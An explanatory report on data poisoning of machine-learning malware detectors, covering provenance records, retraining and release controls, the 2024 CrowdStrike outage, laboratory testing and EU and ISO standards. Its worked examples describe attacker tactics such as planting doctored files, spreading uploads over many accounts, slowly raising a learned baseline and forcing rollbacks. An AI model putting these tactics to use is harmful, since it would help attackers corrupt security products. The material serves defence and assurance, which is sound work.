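### Finding and removing a bad batch

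Records help against outsiders by letting the vendor trace and remove the files they planted. Suppose customers complain that model 8.14 blocks the genuine ledger.exe. The vendor searches its training data for similar files labelled malicious and finds 40 doctored copies, all uploaded anonymously on 6 March. It then looks for other files that arrived the same way around the same time, since the attacker may have had more than one target. The model records show which releases were trained on the batch. The vendor removes the batch, retrains, and checks that the new model allows the genuine ledger.exe.

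If the vendor trains each model from scratch, leaving the batch out removes its direct influence. Many vendors instead continue training from the previous model, so the planted files may still affect the model after the vendor deletes them. The vendor then has to retrain from the last model that predates the batch, which is possible only if it kept that model and the later data. Partition voting, described earlier, reduces the retraining because only the models that learned from the batch have to be retrained.

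Someone has to suspect a problem before any of this begins, and missed malware is much less likely to raise suspicion than a false alarm. A careful attacker can also spread uploads over many accounts and several months, leaving no obvious batch.

Source records are more useful before release, because they let the vendor separate public submissions from collections it has reason to trust. The vendor can build its test set only from the trusted collections, so that an attacker's files do not affect the results. It can also train a second model without the public submissions and have analysts examine the files on which the two models disagree. Many disagreements will be over genuine new malware that appeared only in the public submissions, so a disagreement alone does not prove that someone tampered with the training data.

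Another option is to give less weight to doubtful sources. Training normally tries to reduce the total error over all samples. With weights, it reduces:

total error = Σ wₛ × (error on each sample from source s)

If analysts' own samples have weight 1 and anonymous uploads have weight 0.1, 100 planted files count roughly as much as ten of the analysts' samples. That reduction may not be enough to stop an attack, since even five planted files per target succeeded more than half the time in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough, because a hundred different files with low weights need not have the same effect as ten with full weight, but it suggests that a vendor should test its weights against planted files before relying on them. Low weights also slow the detector's learning from genuine new malware, much of which arrives through the same public services.

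Vendors need to check trusted sources too, because attackers can get crafted data into customer telemetry and partners' feeds. If a vendor gives high weights to whole categories of sources without examining the data that enters them, an attacker can gain more influence over training just by using one of those categories.

### Why vendors keep training data secret

Vendors have reasons to withhold their training data. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest suppliers of base models treat their data and its origins as trade secrets. A security vendor that builds on such a model may be unable to obtain this information. Rhode adds that security data is sensitive and commercially valuable, so firms share little of it. Customers may also object to anyone else seeing their files or network activity. Federated learning, which trains on customers' machines without collecting the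 raw data, eases the privacy problem but makes provenance harder to establish, because the vendor no longer holds the samples it would need to trace.

Disclosure can also help attackers. If a vendor published the hashes of its training files, an attacker could check which planted files had been accepted. If it published the number of engines that must agree on a label, the attacker would know how many to fool. But secrecy alone is a weak defence, because Yang and colleagues' attack needed no knowledge of the detectors.

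Despite these objections, a vendor can state what share of its training files comes from public services, partners, customers and its own analysts, and how it labels each group. This reveals no customer's files, and an attacker learns little beyond what they could already infer from VirusTotal's public terms. A vendor that can't produce these figures probably doesn't keep the records.

For more detail, the vendor can let an independent auditor see the records under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor should choose the samples. If 2% of the training files had no usable record, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that could eventually let an auditor make some of these checks without seeing the data. The vendor commits cryptographically to its training data and model, and the auditor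 then requests calculations on them, each returned with a proof that it was done correctly. If the committed data included source fields, an auditor could ask how many files came from anonymous uploads, but the answer would be reliable only if the vendor had entered those fields accurately.

Friedman and Leiserson also suggest that a customer can ask for a formal statement or outside assessment on one specific point instead of full disclosure. They acknowledge that statements about private records depend on the vendor's honesty, though contract law and penalties for false claims give the vendor a reason to be careful. These deterrents work only if the statement is precise. A customer can ask the vendor to demonstrate a promise such as "we can identify, within one working day, every released model that learned from a given file", but "we track the provenance of our data" would be hard to prove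 false.

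## Controls on retraining and on releasing updates

When a vendor traces a bad file to every released model that learned from it, customers are already running those models. Controls on retraining and release aim to catch the file earlier or limit how many customers it affects. Each retraining on fresh data gives attackers a new opportunity, but a detector that never retrains gets worse at recognising current malware.

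Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding at each retraining (an invented figure). If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n retrainings would be:

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 2% chance of success at each retraining and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 22% with monthly retraining and 65% with weekly retraining. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one attempt will probably stop a similar one the next week, but planted files that get through may stay in the training data and accumulate. Dolejš and colleagues leave repeated poisoning over several rounds to future work. A vendor that quotes a success rate or a budget should therefore say whether it applies to one retraining or to a year of them.

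### Checks at ingestion

A source quota limits how much of the training data any one source can supply. Quotas on individual accounts do little at a public scanning service, where an attacker can open more accounts. A single quota on all anonymous uploads is harder to get around but far too loose. If a vendor took in 560,000 files a day and allowed 10% of them to be anonymous, it could admit 56,000 anonymous files a day. Some of the attacks in Yang and colleagues' experiment needed only five files.

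A limit on near-duplicates is more precise, because it restricts how many files similar to a single program can enter the training data. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the number of these files or their weight in training. They suggest finding them through similarity hashes, file structure or a model's learned features, but they did not test this defence. The vendor also has to decide what counts as similar. Dolejš and colleagues treated files as near-duplicates if their similarity hashes were within a distance of 30. A strict limit discards useful data, since real malware families come in many variants. If the vendor keeps whichever copies arrive first, an attacker can use up the limit before the genuine file appears.

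The vendor can also search for near-duplicates with opposite labels, such as the real ledger.exe and a doctored copy. If the vendor has the real program from a trusted source, software can find the conflicting labels automatically. This works less well for new malware, because the vendor has no trusted copy to compare against. For example, an attacker can plant files similar to a ransomware program, labelled harmless, before releasing the ransomware.

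With a quarantine delay, the vendor keeps public submissions out of training for a set time, then rescans them and trains on the later label. In the invented record for ledger.exe, the label changed after two weeks, so a three-week quarantine would have kept the false label out of model 8.14. A delay also gives people time to notice an attack. In 2013, Microsoft's product began blocking printer software within a day of taking in the doctored files.

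The drawback is that the detector learns about new malware three weeks late. A vendor can write signatures for new samples immediately and delay only training on those samples, although the 2013 case shows that automatically written signatures need checks too. Rescanning is also useless if no engine corrects its mistake.

Yang and colleagues suggest further checks on a file when engines disagree, when the number of detections is close to the labelling threshold, or when the label changes abruptly. The checks could be a sandbox run, an analyst's inspection or a trusted internal label. Analysts cannot do most of these checks. If 1% of 560,000 daily files each took an analyst ten minutes, the vendor would need about 117 analysts working eight-hour days.

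Automated second opinions also vary in value. The three-model filter stopped 95.6% of Dolejš and colleagues' most heavily altered files, but two of its models caught only 25.0% and 18.4% on their own. A check that starts only when engines disagree can miss an attack. It would have missed the altered malware in Yang and colleagues' experiment because all 13 engines let it through.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

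Before release, the vendor should run the old and new models on the same reference set, with labels that analysts have verified. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for the comparison because corrected errors offset new ones. If the new model corrects c of the old model's errors and makes d new ones on N files, accuracy changes by (c − d)/N, which is zero whenever c equals d, however large they are.

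In the following example, all the numbers are invented. A vendor compares two models on 500,000 files.

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 494,400 | 600 |
| New model wrong | 600 | 4,400 |

Each model is right on 495,000 files, or 99.0%, so a release rule based on accuracy would approve the new one. But 1,200 verdicts changed, 600 of them from right to wrong. These new errors include 40 harmless programs digitally signed by the publisher of ledger.exe. They are the only files from that publisher in the set, and the new model blocks all of them.

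Reviewing all 1,200 flips would reveal the problem. A reviewer who checked a random 50 would see one or two of the firm's programs on average and might not suspect a problem. Grouping the flips by signer makes the pattern obvious. Only 0.24% of all files flipped, so chance alone would produce about 0.1 flips among the firm's 40 files, but all 40 flipped. The vendor can also group flips by malware family and file type.

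An attacker who planted doctored copies could have caused this pattern, but so could criminals who stole the firm's signing certificate and used it on real malware, from which the detector then learned. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) describes an actual false alarm that was similarly hard to explain. In May 2026, Microsoft's Defender antivirus program quarantined two DigiCert root certificates, which computers use to decide which other certificates to trust. A later update restored them.

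Microsoft had not explained the error when iTnews reported it. Researchers suspected a link to an earlier theft of codes used for 60 signing certificates, some of which had ended up on malware, but the two root certificates were not involved in that theft. There is no evidence that anyone poisoned Defender or that a learned model made the mistake. Testing against a reference set that included common root certificates would probably have caught the error before release, whatever its cause.

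In the invented example, the vendor would hold back the new model and use its provenance records to trace new training files that resemble the 40 programs. It could do this only because the firm's software was in the reference set. To cover rarer programs, a vendor can run the new model alongside the old one on customers' machines and record where the two disagree, without acting on the new verdicts. This uses customers' computing power and sends more of their data to the vendor. Neither comparison is likely to reveal a backdoor, because the files normally won't contain the trigger until the attacker uses it.

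A list of flips would also have shown the loss of recall that ROC AUC did not show in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment. The vendor should compare each new model with one from several months earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor, because a patient attacker might change five of the 40 verdicts in each of eight releases.

Different people should approve the data and the model. The data reviewer checks the sources, quotas and label conflicts in a new batch and signs the hash of its file list. The model reviewer checks the verdicts that changed from the previous model and confirms that the new model was trained on that exact list. An employee who plants false labels then cannot approve the model that learned from them. Separate approval does little against an outsider whose files look normal to both reviewers. A vendor that retrains every day will probably have to automate routine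 approvals and send only unusual results to people.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running Falcon, its protection software, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026). The fault was in a file of hand-written rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes as separate from the product's AI models. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says an outside review agreed that attackers could not exploit the bug. Although the cause was not poisoning, the case is the best-documented example of a security update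 reaching customers without enough checks.

The rules in the file could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the Falcon program on each machine supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February but had done no harm, because every earlier rule accepted any value in the 21st field and the program never had to look one up. One of two new rules in the July file required a particular value in that field. When Falcon tried to check it, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

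Several checks failed because none of them tested whether Falcon supplied a value for the 21st field. The automated tests for this kind of rule used 12 cases, all of which accepted any value in that field. The validator, which checked each file before release, assumed Falcon would supply 21 values. Earlier files had worked on customers' machines, but they had not used the field either. A vendor that tests a detector on files from its own training feed runs a similar risk, because the test files may have the same gaps as the training files.

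TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, drawing on the company's preliminary review, reports that CrowdStrike already released updates to the Falcon program in stages, starting with its own machines. For the rule files, it relied on the validator instead. CrowdStrike says its AI models were part of the program updates, so the staged process covered the models but not the file that caused the outage. A buyer should ask which kinds of update a vendor's release process covers.

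VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity* gives the length of the outage as 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing and restarting. The number of Windows machines running Falcon that were online did not return to about 99% of its level before the update until 29 July.

CrowdStrike says it corrected the number of values and stopped the program from reading past the end of the list. It says it also began testing every field with specific values and releasing rule files in stages, gave customers more control over when they receive those files, and hired two outside firms to review its code. According to the company's *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 Falcon could detect repeated crashes and switch itself to a safe mode, and customers could set different schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a machine on a chosen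 version of the rules.

Microsoft (2024) announced that security firms in its Virus Initiative, a partnership programme for antivirus makers, would have to release all product updates gradually and monitor the results. It also set out to let security products run outside the kernel, the core of Windows, because a failure there can crash the machine. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected partners a private preview of the platform for this in July 2025. The platform became generally available on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), which lists Falcon support for the first quarter of 2027.

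CrowdStrike describes the new platform as an addition to its kernel protection. ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that Microsoft has not banned security products from the kernel, and that a product running outside the kernel can still apply the wrong rules. Running outside the kernel should limit the damage from another crash like the one in July 2024, but a poisoned detector would still give the same wrong verdicts.

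### Signing, staged release and rollback

A vendor signs a model with a secret key, and the product refuses any model without a valid signature. Someone who breaks into the download server then cannot replace the model, provided the key is stored elsewhere. Signing does not protect against earlier poisoning. Models trained on tainted data go out as routine updates, as MITRE D3FEND notes, and the vendor will sign them like any others. The signature should also cover the version number, so that an attacker cannot send customers an old, genuine model with known weaknesses. If the vendor needs to return to an older model, it can re-sign it under a new number.

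In a staged release, a vendor sends an update to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, called rings, if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike says it watches each ring for crashes, sudden increases in false alarms and performance problems, and withdraws the update if it finds any. Microsoft says it watches similar signals, including false alarms, before widening a Defender release, and can revert or reissue an update remotely. These are the vendors' own accounts. They describe updates in general, so a buyer would have to ask whether retrained models go through the same stages.

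The first rings should resemble the customers as a whole. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's David Weston says that rings protect against "false assumptions" about location and hardware. A ring made up only of the vendor's office computers would be a poor test of how an update behaves in a hospital or a factory.

Staged release works well against a fault that crashes most machines, but much less well against a targeted false alarm. Suppose the vendor in the invented example releases its new model without checking the flips, and one machine in 50,000 runs software from the firm behind ledger.exe. A first ring of 10,000 randomly chosen machines has only an 18% chance of including one of those machines. A ring of 100,000 has an 86% chance, but one or two complaints would hardly change the overall false alarm rate. If the attack made the detector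 miss malware instead, the attacker could wait to use that malware until every customer had the new model.

Automatic rollback returns machines to the previous model when a measurement passes a limit set in advance. Each machine should keep that model locally, in case the update cuts the machine off from the network. An attacker who already knows how to evade the previous model can exploit rollback by causing enough false alarms to trigger it. The vendor therefore needs to investigate each rollback before treating the problem as solved.

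Customers who control when they install updates can wait for others to find the faults, or test an update on less important machines first. Keeping an old version also lets them run the frozen-copy trial described under tests for buyers. But delaying updates weakens protection against new malware, and a customer who stays on a faulty version won't get the fix.

### After release

Since customers seldom notice missed malware, the vendor has to look for it. It can run the current and previous models on files that analysts have recently confirmed as malicious. If the current model misses a group of related files that the previous one catches, the vendor should examine the training data added in between. The vendor can also keep the previous model running on its own servers for a few weeks and compare the two models' verdicts on incoming files.

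A narrow fix is often the quickest repair. ThreatDown, which sells security software to businesses, says it can issue a single detection fix when a problem affects a very small share of customers, and has other measures for larger problems. In the invented example, such a fix might allow the 40 blocked programs by their hashes. The model would still associate the firm's software with malware, so it might block the next version of ledger.exe, as Kaspersky Lab's products blocked new releases in 2012.

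After retraining without the planted files, the vendor should compare the repaired model with both the faulty one and the last good one. All 40 verdicts should return to harmless. If many other verdicts change, the vendor may have removed too much data or missed part of the attack. Occasional practice runs with a harmless test batch would show how long a repair takes and whether the vendor's records are good enough for it.

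The vendor also needs to tell customers which versions were affected and between which dates. For false alarms, customers need a list of the blocked files so they can restore them. For missed malware, they need enough detail to search their own records, because an intruder may have got in while the detector was failing, and correcting the model won't uncover existing infections.

### Learning from customers

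When an analyst marks an alarm as false, the product may allow that file only on the customer's own network. An intruder with a stolen analyst account could exploit this against that one company. If the vendor also uses the analyst's response as a training label, anyone who buys a licence could try to influence the detector for every customer.

A buyer should be able to decide which employees may dismiss an alarm, require a second person to approve the dismissal of serious ones, and set an expiry date on local exceptions. The safest rule for feedback that affects all customers is to treat each response as a request for the vendor to review the file, not as a label. A vendor that receives too many responses to review could require several unrelated customers to agree, and count each customer only once per group of similar files. Trial accounts should not count, because an attacker can open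 as many as necessary.

Products that learn normal behaviour from a customer's network can change without anyone pressing a button. A simple product might update its baseline b each day from that day's activity x:

new b = (1 − α) × old b + α × x

α sets how quickly the baseline moves. Suppose a server normally uploads 2 GB a day, and an intruder wants to upload 20 GB a day without triggering an alarm. The intruder can gradually raise the baseline by uploading as much as the product allows each day. The next table compares this with a legitimate change, in which the company starts a new backup that uploads 10 GB a day. The settings are invented.

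| Learning speed α | Product raises an alarm at | Days for the intruder to reach 20 GB unnoticed | Days of false alarms after the honest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 1 GB above baseline | 34 | 3 |
| 0.1 | more than 1 GB above baseline | 170 | 20 |
| 0.1 | more than 50% above baseline | 39 | 9 |

A baseline that updates more slowly delays the intruder but produces more false alarms after a legitimate change in behavior. A limit set as a percentage of the baseline helps the intruder because the permitted increase grows with the baseline. Some products might avoid learning from days on which they raised an alarm, but this would not stop an intruder who never triggers one.

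The product can instead keep an old copy of the baseline and send any large change since then to an analyst for approval. In the second row of the table, the intruder raises the baseline by 0.1 GB a day. If the product sent the baseline for approval whenever it had doubled within 90 days, the analyst would see the change after 20 days, when the intruder could upload only about 5 GB a day.

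## Independent tests, certificates and legal duties

Most of the evidence about vendors' release controls comes from the vendors themselves. Outside confirmation could come from product-testing laboratories, from auditors who check a vendor against a published standard, or from legal duties. The best-known laboratories measure whether a product stops current attacks, and they do not try to poison it. The standards cover training data, but an audit against them mostly shows that the vendor keeps records and follows procedures. The provision of the EU's AI Act that names data poisoning probably doesn't apply to most security products.

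### What the laboratories measure

The German laboratory AV-TEST runs two kinds of protection test, according to its *Test Modules under Windows*. In one, the test machines open websites and emails carrying malware that AV-TEST found within the previous 24 hours. In the other, the products scan widespread malware from the previous four weeks, and the laboratory then runs whatever the scan missed. The products are online and up to date throughout. AV-TEST also counts false alarms. Vendors may choose the settings for their business products, so a buyer with different settings may get different results.

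AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, sends every product to the same malicious web address at the same moment and watches for changes to the machine. Testers install the latest updates before each test case, according to its *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*. *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?* explains that the laboratory runs most real-world samples within minutes of finding them, usually before they appear on VirusTotal, because a vendor with more time could pick up detections from online multi-scanning services.

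These tests show buyers whether a product stops the malware now in circulation. They are poorly suited to finding a targeted poisoning attack, because the attacker can hold back the protected malware until the attack begins, so a laboratory that collects malware from the internet will not have it. AV-Comparatives cautions that a score of 100% covers only the samples in that test.

A targeted false alarm would be just as hard to find. AV-Comparatives checks about a thousand popular web domains and about a hundred applications, mostly top or recommended downloads, and a few clean files that caused disputes in earlier months. A small bookkeeping program like ledger.exe is unlikely to be among them. Even if the laboratory chose its hundred applications at random from all software, a product that wrongly blocked 3% of programs would have about a 5% chance of passing with no false alarms.

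Both laboratories also score the whole product, whichever component blocks the attack. This is fair to customers, who care about the outcome, but it can hide damage to the learned detector. If poisoning made the detector miss an extra 10% of malware and the other components caught nine tenths of what it missed, the product's score would fall by one percentage point. The score could easily change that much between two rounds of testing because the malware was different.

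Comparing one test round with another is a weak way to judge retraining. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Tests* lists a round for July to October 2026. A vendor that retrains every week would release about 17 models in those four months, and the published score would combine the results of them all. To isolate the effect of retraining, a laboratory would have to run the old and new models on the same files.

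SE Labs, a British laboratory, and MITRE, the American non-profit behind the attack catalogues mentioned earlier, concentrate on complete intrusions. SE Labs' testers carry out attacks from first contact to data theft, and they also check how the product treats legitimate software. MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations reproduce the known methods of particular criminal or state groups and record what each product detected at each step. MITRE doesn't rank the products. Vendors can change their settings during an evaluation and repeat some steps, and MITRE labels the results of those repeats.

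| Test | Attacks prepared or altered for the test | Poisoned training data | Old and new models on the same files |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST | Yes, in a separate advanced test | No | No |
| AV-Comparatives, Real-World Protection | No, it uses malware found online | No | No |
| SE Labs | Yes, in its targeted attacks | No | Not routinely |
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Yes, re-creations of known methods | No | No |

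AV-TEST's advanced test comes closest to an evasion test. AV-TEST's *Disguise and deception* describes a round in which it tested 21 products against data stealers and ransomware that the testers had disguised. Its *Advanced testing confronting malware lurking in seemingly harmless software* describes the September and October 2025 round, in which it tested 19 products in ten attack scenarios. The disguises are realistic, but AV-TEST uses the same ones for every product. A real attacker would keep changing the disguise until it got past the victim's product.

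In a 2018 test for Cylance, SE Labs ran a 2015 version of the company's product against malware that appeared later. Such a test shows how well a frozen model handles new malware. It can't show whether retraining lets an attacker's files into the training data, because the frozen model isn't retrained.

### AMTSO's rules and the problem of made-up samples

The laboratories and many vendors belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which publishes rules for testing. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) governs what testers and vendors tell each other and how. A test report's claim to comply with this standard is about the tester's conduct and is not evidence that the product resists steering.

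AMTSO's *Documents* lists archived guidance from 2008 to 2016 on subjects such as false alarms, network products and targeted attacks. None of the titles concerns machine learning. The organization's AI Security Working Group released its first guidelines in June 2026, according to AMTSO (2026), and the members adopted them on 2 September. The guidelines cover products that protect AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks.

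The June draft of AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) excluded data poisoning and model backdoors when a test involves no agent behaviour. It also excluded ordinary malware and email testing, unless the malware or email controls are part of a claim to protect agents. The guidelines therefore do not cover poisoning tests of a malware scanner with a learned detector.

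Some of the draft's methods would still help a tester design such a test. The tester first confirms that an attack works with the security product switched off, so that a broken attack does not count as a success for the product. The tester separately records cases where the underlying language model refuses a malicious instruction by itself. The tester repeats runs whose outcomes vary and reports the spread. If the tester resets the product between an innocent first stage and a malicious second one, the report should state that the test did not cover a learned baseline. This last rule is relevant to products that learn on the customer's network, where an intruder may first train the product to accept the behaviour that follows.

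Testers have disagreed for longer about whether they may make or alter malware at all. AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016) presents both sides without endorsing either. Supporters point out that vendors advertise protection against unseen malware, and that testers can be sure a sample is new only if they make it themselves. Opponents reply that new malware is plentiful and that artificial samples may not resemble real attacks. They also worry that vendors who receive the samples their products missed will add them to their collections, although no customer will ever encounter those files.

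The two sides also disagree on what counts as making malware. Some consider any change to an existing file a new variant, while others object only if the change adds a new function. Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's product by appending bytes to malicious programs, a change that falls within this dispute. A laboratory that refused to alter samples could not have found the weakness that way. *Sample creation not considered harmful* (Medeiros Nunes de Castro and Aycock, 2013) found that testing standards favour existing malware and common platforms, and offer little guidance for evaluating new kinds of security technology.

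Poisoning makes the opponents' worry about collections much more serious. To test a live product, a laboratory would have to plant crafted files in the feeds the vendor trains on. Other vendors use the same feeds, so the experiment could make unrelated products block harmless software, as the attack on Microsoft did in 2013. A responsible test needs a sealed copy of the vendor's pipeline, including its labelling and filtering steps. An outside laboratory can't build that copy without the vendor's help, which is probably one reason no public poisoning test exists.

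### Why a fixed test overstates resistance

A laboratory usually runs the same set of attacks against every product. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get past it. Researchers who retested published defences this way have repeatedly found them much less robust than reported, because the original tests had used attacks that the defences happened to stop.

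The direction of the error follows from how the two tests work. Let s(a) be the success rate of attack a against a product, L the list of attacks in a fixed test, and A all the attacks open to a real attacker. Since L is part of A:

highest s(a) in L ≤ highest s(a) in A

A fixed test can show that a product is at least as vulnerable as the test found, but it can't rule out a more successful attack. Vendors widen the gap between test results and actual vulnerability when they tune a product to the known attacks. They may not intend to deceive anyone, since fixing whatever failed the last test is normal engineering.

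A block rate measured on a fixed test set also doesn't account for repeated attempts. Suppose a product blocks 95% of the altered malware in such a set. An attacker with one blocked file can make 20 altered versions and test each against a purchased copy of the product. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one gets through about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an attacker can also learn from each failure and improve later attempts.

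In a poisoning test, an adaptive tester would study the vendor's rules for accepting files and then design an attack to get around them. If the rules include a three-week quarantine, the tester would look for false labels that last longer than that. None of the poisoning defences described earlier was tested this way.

Laboratories still have good reasons to keep a fixed set. Every product faces the same conditions, another tester can repeat the work, and readers can compare the scores. An adaptive result depends on the tester's skill, time and access, so a failed attack may show only that the tester gave up early. A vendor that reports an adaptive test should therefore state who did it, what they knew about the defence, how long they worked and which changes they tried. Scores from two such tests should not go into one ranking unless the testers had similar access and made a similar effort.

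### Codes and standards for AI security

The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how to follow it for systems such as chatbots and a fraud detector. The guide includes data poisoning and backdoors among the threats that the measures address. It does not cover how to verify that a company conforms, because standards bodies have a separate process for that.

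In April 2025, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) launched a technical specification based on the code, with 13 core principles (ETSI, 2025). A revised version became a full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The text, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A vendor can claim to conform without following the recommendations.

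| Subject | What ETSI expects of a developer | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Requirement |
| Poisoning | Cover data poisoning when modelling threats | Recommendation |
| Public training data | Document how it was obtained, where it came from and how the model uses it | Requirement |
| Detail of those records | Include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time | Recommendation |
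| Learning from feedback | Repeat the checks on data when revising the model | Requirement |
| Major updates | Treat the result as a new model and test it again | Recommendation |
| Outside testing | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Recommendation |
| Unsolved threats | Tell the organizations that run the system | Requirement |

ETSI defines an adversarial attack as the use of specially crafted inputs to make a model fail, and classes data poisoning as one type. Although the requirement in the first row seems to demand a result, it doesn't specify the attacker's access, the number of planted files or a limit on the success rate, so it lacks most of what the first section required of a testable claim. An assessor can confirm that the vendor took measures against attack, but the standard doesn't specify how well those measures must work.

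The requirement on public training data is more concrete. ETSI explains that developers usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so they need records to find out whether a reported attack affected them. The last row of the table may be the most useful to a buyer, because a vendor that knows it can't prevent some kind of poisoning has to tell its customers' operators, who can then plan for it.

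ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformance with the standard. Conformance does not by itself satisfy any EU law. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists no directive or regulation for the standard. ETSI also notes that some risk remains in an AI system whatever controls its operators apply.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the standard a vendor is most likely to mention, because accredited auditors issue certificates for it. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to run its AI work. One control calls for a documented process for recording where data came from. Others cover data quality, testing and monitoring, and the accompanying guidance gives data poisoning as an example of a threat to consider. A company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. The auditor checks that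 the chosen controls exist and that staff follow them.

A buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should read its scope, because a large vendor might have certification only for the team that runs its customer-service chatbot, which would not cover its malware detector. The buyer can also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and its reasons for leaving out others.

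ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, including poisoning and evasion. The guidance helps a vendor choose defences, but it contains no requirements that an auditor could certify against. A vendor therefore cannot accurately claim to be "certified to ISO/IEC 27090", even if it has followed the guidance carefully.

In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. One part covers securing AI systems and another covers using AI for defence, so a learned detector falls under both. The draft treats the origin of data as part of supply-chain security. Organizations use the framework voluntarily to set priorities, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. Both the ISO/IEC guidance and the profile started as drafts, so a vendor that cites either should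 say which version it followed.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) follows the ETSI standard in its 2026 guidance for public bodies, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. The guidance turns the standard's principles into questions for the organization that buys or runs a system. These include whether validation checks protect the training data against poisoning, whether staff compare incoming data with its provenance records, whether they have tested a rollback, and whether the supplier has provided independent assurance reports. The guidance is advisory, and the centre says it does not endorse any product or approach. On its web page, NCSC-IE still marks two companion resources, a mapping to Ireland's recommended security framework and a spreadsheet for recording evidence, as "coming soon".

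None of these documents sets a maximum success rate for a poisoning attack. An assessor may examine results, such as a report of the vendor's own tests, but the vendor decides what to test and what counts as a pass. Two vendors could therefore conform equally well even if their detectors differ greatly in how well they resist poisoning.

### The EU's AI Act

Few laws address crafted training inputs as directly as the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to the manipulation of training data. The same requirement covers inputs designed to cause mistakes and the poisoning of pre-trained components, which would include a base model from another supplier. Article 10 also requires proper data management, including information about where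 the data came from.

But the duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a security product is usually not one. It would most likely qualify under Annex III of the act, which lists AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides interpretation and does not create duties of its own, but given this one, an ordinary malware scanner is almost certainly not a safety component, even if it protects a power station.

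Products with another purpose might still qualify, because Annex III also covers some AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. A tool that monitors user behaviour for signs of a stolen account is probably outside this category, but one that also scores employees' conduct for managers might be included. The classification would depend heavily on how the vendor describes the intended use.

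The high-risk duties also have new start dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until the relevant date, a vendor that advertises compliance with Article 15 is describing either preparation for a future duty or a voluntary choice.

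Even a high-risk product might not need an outside audit. For most Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Later retraining does not require a new assessment if the provider planned the changes in advance and documented them in the first one. The act could therefore require a vendor to defend against poisoning without giving buyers any independent evidence that the defence works.

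### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act affects security products far more directly. It covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU, with stricter assessment for certain products classed as "important". Class I of these important products includes software that searches for, removes or quarantines malware, and systems that collect and analyse security events. Class II includes firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems.

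| | Class I, such as antivirus software | Class II, such as intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Allowed if the vendor fully applies recognised standards or an accepted certification scheme | Not allowed |
| Outside assessment | Needed otherwise | Always needed |

Under the act as adopted in 2024, the vendor's duty to report attacks starts on 11 September 2026 and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. By then, a vendor must have assessed its product's cybersecurity risks and designed the product accordingly. It must ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect data and programs against unauthorized changes, and keep a list of software components. It must also fix vulnerabilities promptly, distribute updates securely and check the components it takes from other suppliers.

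The essential requirements do not mention training data or poisoning. A vendor could reasonably treat poisoning as one of the risks it has to assess, and a careful assessor might insist on it. The duty to check outside components should also cover a purchased base model. But rules about unauthorized changes are hard to apply to a crafted file that arrives through an ordinary public feed, because the vendor's own system accepted the file and nobody altered the product without permission. It is unclear how assessors will treat this case, and the common standards for each type of product may settle it.

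A vendor must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that affects the product's compliance or intended purpose. Routine retraining probably doesn't count, since the product still does the same job. An outside assessor might therefore examine a model in 2027, and by 2029 customers could be using a version that has been retrained a hundred times without another assessment.

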